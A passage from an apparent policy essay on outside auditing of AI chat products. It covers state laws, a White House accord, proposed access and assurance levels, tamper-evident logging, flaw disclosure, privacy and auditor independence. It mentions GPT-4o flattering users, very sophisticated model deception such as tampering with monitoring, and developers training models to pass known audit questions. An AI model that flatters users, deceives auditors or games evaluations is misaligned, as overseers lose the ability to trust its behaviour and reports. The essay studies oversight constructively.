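The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. These rules may not exclude a consultancy that helped design the controls under audit, but the auditor's report must disclose conflicts of interest.

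The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The Act does not specifically require the developer to provide access to weights, prompts or change logs, so the auditor would have to argue that the audit required them.

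The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports, explains any material deviations, and assesses internal controls. This resembles an audit of a company's safety procedures more than an investigation of a failure, and an auditor might do it properly without ever querying the model.

The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with a summary, but may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The copy it sends to the state can have the same redactions. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so a later investigation could at least ask for it.

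Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent. The Act also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. This prohibition would not normally cover a misleading post-mortem about flattery or a coding tool.

OpenAI supports the three state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

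#### Who may call themselves an auditor

California and Virginia are also trying to regulate AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. In Virginia, HB 797 only directs a state commission to study licensing and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could take up in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of them.

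California's register might unintentionally cover journalists and academics who test chatbots without the company's consent if regulators read "AI audit" broadly. The definition matters because these auditors have the least access and the most independence.

Good standards for auditors won't by themselves produce good measurements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

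### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. The developer sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all three.

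These controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. "Alignment" could include sycophancy, which would make the accord broader than the state laws. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

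Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who can provide it. The criticism still seems right, and it is especially pressing because the companies had less than a month after the announcement to hire an auditor.

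### Which parts of a product the rules reach

For each part of a chat product, the table gives the rule or right that comes closest to revealing it, with its main limit:

| Part | Closest rule or right | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act | Only the AI Office and experts it appoints get in |
| System prompt | Model report under the Code of Practice | Goes to the AI Office and may be months old |
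| Memory | A user's GDPR right to their own data | Doesn't show which memories shaped an answer |
| Retrieved text | No rule designed for it | The company may not keep a full record |
| Routing and serving software | Article 92 access to hosting infrastructure, as listed in the draft procedure | The investigation must concern compliance or systemic risk |
| Routine updates | State transparency reports | Only new or "substantially modified" models |

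The table suggests that the law gives outsiders the least help with the parts that change most often.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Outsiders who can't get access under any of these rules have to test the product as customers and accept the company's terms. The consumer terms that OpenAI introduced in December 2024 forbade users to extract output automatically, get around rate limits or safeguards, or try to discover the "underlying components" of its services. Read literally, those terms prohibited many of the methods that auditors use to work out which component caused a failure. A researcher who uses a script to send ChatGPT 2,000 questions could lose their account, even if OpenAI never sues.

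In late 2023, the artist Reid Southen tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. It did, and after Southen published some of the results, Midjourney banned his account.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that such terms discourage good-faith research, and propose two commitments from developers. A legal safe harbour would commit developers not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect these researchers from account suspension, for example by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for them, and would give those who are suspended a fair appeal.

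The technical part probably matters more in practice, because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher if a fraud filter closes their account. Companies might reply that they can't distinguish an auditor from an attacker by looking at prompts, since both try to produce harmful answers. Having a third party vouch for researchers is meant to solve this, although it would favour those at established institutions. Longpre and colleagues reject the companies' own research access programmes as a substitute because the companies choose who takes part.

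More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter in support. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. The EU's Code of Practice later adopted part of the idea. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators, but the promise covers only those whom the company has admitted and who follow rules such as protecting user data and giving the company time to fix a flaw before publishing.

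### What a lawsuit can open up

Courts can order access that no contract or safety law provides. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, based partly on ChatGPT answers that reproduced its articles. OpenAI complained that the newspaper had obtained these answers with "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms of use. This shows that companies sometimes use those terms against people who publish unwelcome tests.

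During the case, OpenAI had to let the plaintiffs' experts search its training data on computers it controlled. In November 2025 a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Researchers who rely on donated chats have worked with a tiny fraction as many.

But litigation is a slow and narrow form of audit. The court ordered OpenAI to produce the conversations almost two years after the lawsuit began, by which time the company had replaced several of the models involved. Plaintiffs can demand only evidence that bears on their claims, and confidentiality orders usually stop them from sharing it. The lawyers were looking for copied news articles in the twenty million conversations, which might also reveal a great deal about sycophancy or memory.

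### How much developers actually disclose

Academics at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about how it builds a model, what the model is like, and how people use it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies. The average was about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

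The fall is partly due to the 2025 edition changing the questions and adding companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, but these changes do not explain the low average as easily. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people used the models after release and with what effects. The lack of information about training data is the most serious gap for tracing learned habits such as the goblins.

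Even a high score wouldn't guarantee that outsiders could diagnose a failure, because the index measures whether a company discloses a kind of information, not whether the disclosure is complete. For example, the 2023 and 2024 editions awarded a point for a change log. Claude Code has one, but ArkNill found entries missing from it.

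## Which disclosures and access would make failures diagnosable?

Outside auditors often can't get the information they need. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, lists access to information among the main challenges for firms that check AI systems. Several groups have proposed what auditors should be able to see. Most of them focused on dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, so their proposals might not have helped explain why ChatGPT flattered its users or Claude Code became forgetful.

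### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, of the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in the findings and includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What can still escape | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with reasoning text and token scores; safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
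| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; part of the training data; records of decisions and past incidents | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
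| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are rough guesses. In January 2026 the paper estimated that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by mid-year. It said the two higher levels would be possible in 2027 at the earliest, and only with heavy investment. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several of its authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits.

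The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 seems the most valuable for diagnosing failures. An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on the company's own account of how it trained the model. An AAL-2 auditor interviews staff in several departments and uses statistical tests to check that the audited model is the one in the product. Such an auditor at OpenAI in April 2025 could have learned that some expert testers found the new GPT-4o slightly off and that the company launched it anyway. The auditor might also have found the new thumbs-up reward in the training logs by sampling the right ones.

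Besides catastrophic risks, the scheme also covers unintended behaviour and social effects such as addiction to AI, so it would include sycophancy. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which the company changes its prompts, filters, routing, memory or search sources without changing the model, and the audit no longer describes the product.

### How much access is "appropriate"?

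The EU's Code of Practice provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) tries to define it by separating access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper combines these into three access levels (ALs), each adding to the one below, and matches them to three standards in the Code: best practice, state of the art, and "more innovative".

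| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Questions and answers, reasoning text, versions saved during training, a version without safety training, filters on or off | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions, topics in the training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, filter responses | Sampling settings, tool configuration, test methods | At least 20 business days |
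| AL3 | Activations, gradients, the filters themselves | Software around the model, detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

In practice, outside evaluators have had less access. They had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, and they think developers are clearly able to provide AL2.

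The levels suit their purpose of finding out what a model could do in the worst case, but they are less suited to diagnosing ordinary failures. The software that builds an agent's prompts is included only at AL3, which the paper suggests for models with large jumps in capability. But Grok's revived instructions and Claude Code's missing reasoning both came from software of roughly this kind, and neither failure was related to a jump in capability. None of the lists includes a change log, a user's stored memories or reward scores.

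The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, looked at the security side. With support from Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate how far each kind of access could contribute to dangers such as theft of the model, sabotage or an accidental leak:

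- Permission to change the model's internals carries the most risk overall.
- Training data rates high for helping a rival rebuild the model and for accidental exposure.
- System prompts and other configuration never rate above medium.

These ratings are expert judgements, and the paper calls them indicative. It pairs them with security controls, including passwords that expire automatically, logs of the evaluators' own sessions, and secure environments that data can't leave. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and shares responsibility for nearly all the others with the evaluator.

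Hurel and colleagues say they use Charnock and colleagues' three levels, but they put system prompts and raw reasoning text at the middle level instead of the lowest. A company's promise of "level 1 access" could therefore either include or exclude this material, which would matter a great deal to someone investigating Grok.

### Records that can support a verdict

Access to a model today doesn't reveal what the product did last month, which depends on what the company recorded. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that an AI agent's records must meet. The logs that Claude Code's customers analysed in April 2026 met them only in part:

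| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | Claude Code's session logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it | Mostly met, since the logs held every tool call |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, approvals and fallbacks | Apparently not met, since customers couldn't see from them that Claude had lost its earlier reasoning |
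| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a given rule | Not met for reasoning effort, which customers could check only by intercepting traffic |
| Responsibility attribution | Which component or person was responsible | Not met |
| Evidence integrity | That nobody has altered the record | Weak, since the files sat on the customer's own disk |

The paper ranks integrity from no protection, through logs that only allow additions, to hash-chained and finally signed entries. In a hash chain, each entry $e_i$ gets a code calculated from the entry and the code before it:

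$$c_i = H(e_i, c_{i-1})$$

If someone edits an old log entry, every later code in the chain stops matching. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the chain protects outsiders only if they already hold a recent code or the entries carry signatures they can check. Even then, the company could have written a false entry originally.

Logging an agent's tool calls doesn't seem to slow it down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against a policy and writes a signed, chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It also stopped all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

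Aegis records tool calls, though, and a chat product would have to record more. In the notation used earlier, a complete record of one answer must include $M$, $s$, $m$, $r$, $h$, $u$ and $y$, plus the settings and any decision by the router or a filter. The company could store the model and system prompt as version numbers, but it would have to save the retrieved text in full because web pages change. None of these papers measures what that would cost across a billion users.

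Auditors can't fully make up for missing records later. Researchers have described hidden statistical signals that can help identify which agent wrote which part of a text after the logs are gone, but these signals can't show whether the agent broke a rule.

### Reports from people who find faults

Records are most useful when someone knows which ones to examine, and a flaw report can help identify them. In software security, a person who finds a vulnerability commonly reports it privately to the company and allows time for a fix before publishing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a version for AI called coordinated flaw disclosure, which adds fuller documentation of each model, automated checks of reported flaws, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that can change over time.

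*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and other researchers, builds on the safe harbour proposal he led. It calls for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that protect researchers legally, and a system for sending each report to every company the flaw might affect. That system would help a clinic whose chatbot uses one company's model and another's search index.

A process for settling disputes might have helped with Claude Code too. Laurenzo's complaint was in effect a long flaw report. Anthropic rejected its central claim within days, and no neutral party could check the company's telemetry to see who was right. But flaw reports usually describe symptoms, and even a careful reporter can easily get the cause wrong, as happened here.

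### What would have revealed the four causes

Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* discusses how to make the results useful. One test is to check what each kind of evidence would have revealed in failures whose causes the developers later published. The table gives rough judgements. "Yes" means the evidence would probably have identified the cause the developer gave, and "partly" means it would have dated the fault, ruled something out or narrowed the search.

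| Failure | Dated change log | Prompt versions | Pinned snapshots | Switches for single components | Per-request records | Replay with one part changed | Training and reward data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Grok's posts about Hitler | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Claude Code's decline | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
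| ChatGPT's goblins | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

A change log is more useful than its column of "partly" ratings suggests, because outsiders often settled on the wrong explanation and a complete log would have given them good reason to doubt it. It would have shown that the suspicious line in GPT-4o's prompt was too old to be the cause, that a second update preceded Grok's worst posts, and that Claude Code's default effort fell just before its reasoning text began to disappear. Dates alone wouldn't have proved the right explanation in any of these cases.

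For Grok, the "yes" under prompt versions applies only to the prompt the bot was using, not the incomplete version xAI published.

Per-request records and replay are most useful together. A record of a bad Claude Code session would have shown that the program had cleared the model's earlier reasoning. Rerunning the same request with the reasoning restored would have shown how much difference that made. For Grok, replay would also have allowed the test described earlier, running the same prompt on a different model.

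Replay could only have traced the other two faults to somewhere in the weights. To trace them further, to the thumbs-up reward or the Nerdy reward, an auditor would need the training answers and their scores. To be sure of the cause, the auditor would also need to retrain the model without the suspected reward. Few auditors could afford to do that for a frontier model, so it would be more realistic for the auditor to specify the experiment, have the company run it, and check the work.

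#### What can be public

The proposals supply these kinds of evidence unevenly, and much of it doesn't need to be secret:

| Evidence | Closest proposal | Who should see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated change log | AAL-3, as continuous monitoring for changes | Everyone, with a delay for security fixes |
| Prompt versions | AL1, which includes the system prompt | Everyone, apart from details of safeguards |
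| Pinned snapshots | AAL-1 and AL1, which include several model versions | Any researcher, through the API |
| Switches for single components | AAL-1 and AL1 for safety filters; AAL-2 for all safeguards | Users for memory and search, vetted auditors for safeguards |
| Per-request records | Nian and colleagues' five conditions; AAL-3 | The user concerned, and vetted auditors under privacy rules |
| Replay with one part changed | Pakhomov and Nijkamp's method for agents | Vetted auditors, on the company's servers |
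| Training and reward data | AAL-2 for samples; AAL-3 and AL3 for more | Vetted auditors, with a public summary |

AAL-3 comes closest to covering everything, but it may cost millions of dollars a year and perhaps nobody can do it yet. Grouping access into levels has the drawback of tying simpler disclosures to these demanding requirements. A public change log and an archive of prompts don't depend on an audit, and a company could start publishing both before the debate over access to weights is settled.

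Rules that specify the wrong evidence could also do little good. The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that eight factors have to be right for outside assessment to work. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, it warns that a poorly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. A law that gave auditors only the model's weights could fail in a similar way.

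### Trade secrets and stolen models

Companies can reasonably worry that disclosure will help competitors, but change logs pose little of that risk. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from an entry like "We lowered the default effort setting on March 4." Training data and reward designs are much more valuable, so only vetted auditors should see them.

Showing outsiders this kind of material has precedents. Brundage and colleagues point to mergers, in which a "clean team" reads a company's confidential records but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In the New York Times lawsuit, OpenAI had to let opposing experts search its training data on computers OpenAI controlled. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily shown British and American government institutes how their safeguards work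 and where they are weak.

A harder problem is that an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality agreements probably can't prevent this completely. Companies may also label embarrassing information a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditing standards already provide.

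Theft of the weights would be far more serious than a leaked prompt. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is the only example in Hurel and colleagues' paper that began with access for outside researchers. None of the evidence in the tables above requires giving auditors the weights. Snapshots and replays can run on the developer's machines, with the auditor sending requests and receiving results.

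Some risk remains, since token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Secure hardware may eventually reduce this risk. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system from the non-profit OpenMined in which neither side has to reveal its secrets, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

### Users' privacy

The privacy objection to per-request records is stronger than the trade-secret objection to change logs. A record detailed enough to explain a bad answer about medicines would contain the user's question, perhaps an old prescription stored in the system's memory, and a search query based on both. If companies kept such records for everyone, thieves could steal more personal data and courts could order companies to hand over more of it.

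The best reply is probably to give the record to the user, as Claude Code partly does already. A chat product could let users download the full record of an answer, including the memories and web pages the model received. Users who wanted an investigation could then pass the file to an auditor, much as people already donate their chat histories. The files auditors received wouldn't be a representative sample, and the company would have to leave out some text about its safeguards.

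For faults that affect many people, an auditor could work with a small random sample, kept for a few weeks and then deleted. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how auditors collect and keep evidence, which seems right. Under that limit, some failures will stay unexplained because explaining them would expose too much private information.

### Gaming and cost

Published details can help people cheat in two ways. Attackers can exploit a published system prompt, although Hurel and colleagues never rate this risk above medium. Developers who know an auditor's questions can train the model to pass, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run private tests where the company can't watch. Filter details, such as the score at which an answer is blocked, should also stay private. A list of dates and version numbers is hard to exploit in either way.

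Cost matters most to small companies. BSA (2024), a software industry group, points out that they have fewer staff and less money for such measures, and it emphasises the benefits of internal assessments over compulsory outside audits. The cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost a start-up with $5 million in revenue 6% of that revenue. For a company large enough to be covered by the Illinois law, the cost would be negligible.

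Brundage and colleagues aim their scheme at frontier developers, so it mostly avoids this problem. Smaller companies could still publish a change log, since their programmers almost certainly track changes anyway. Keeping old models available costs more because it ties up expensive chips, so a small developer might reasonably keep only the last one or two.

### Who pays the auditor?

Developers usually choose their outside evaluators, though government institutes and academics also test models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* therefore exaggerates slightly when it says that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by firms they select. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports many doubts about the field's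 independence and science.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI evaluators, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds large gaps in these conditions. The check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the forum's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Even an evaluator with no financial ties may soften a report for fear that the company won't invite them back.

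Stricter rules can close the first few gaps. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and auditors who don't depend on one client. From AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to return still has a reason to please it. Removing that pressure would require an independent body to assign the auditors and guarantee their access. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to provide accreditation and funding, which could be a step toward this.

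Finance offers a partial model. BSA notes that company audits rest on strong standards and robust oversight, and Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors. Financial auditors can also be liable for false assurance. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, cites a commenter who thought that if AI auditors faced the same liability, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Such an audit could check whether the system prompt changed on July 7, but an auditor who could be sued might avoid the less clear-cut question of whether a chatbot flatters people too much.

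Auditors also need freedom to pursue questions raised by the evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) calls for no constraints on what investigators examine or how they describe it. The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident fell well short of that standard because it was limited to seven questions agreed in advance.

### Audits that the next update makes obsolete

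An AAL-1 audit takes at least a few weeks. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant twice in about that time, so a model could change twice before its audit report comes out.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check each part of a company about as often as it changes. They could review slow-moving parts, such as how the company decides on launches, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated tests would monitor the product's behaviour continuously. Each certificate would specify the model version and settings it covered, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after an important change. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply to amend its certificate.

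It is hard to decide which changes are important, and the paper acknowledges that there is no agreed threshold. Leaving the decision to the developer would repeat the mistake of April 2025, when OpenAI described the sycophantic update as "subtle". A simpler rule would be to repeat a fixed set of private tests whenever the weights change, whatever effect the developer expects. In GPT-4o's first year, this would have meant five extra rounds of testing. Prompts and routing rules change more often and would need less demanding, automated checks. These checks could run only if the auditor knew of every change, which again requires a complete change log.
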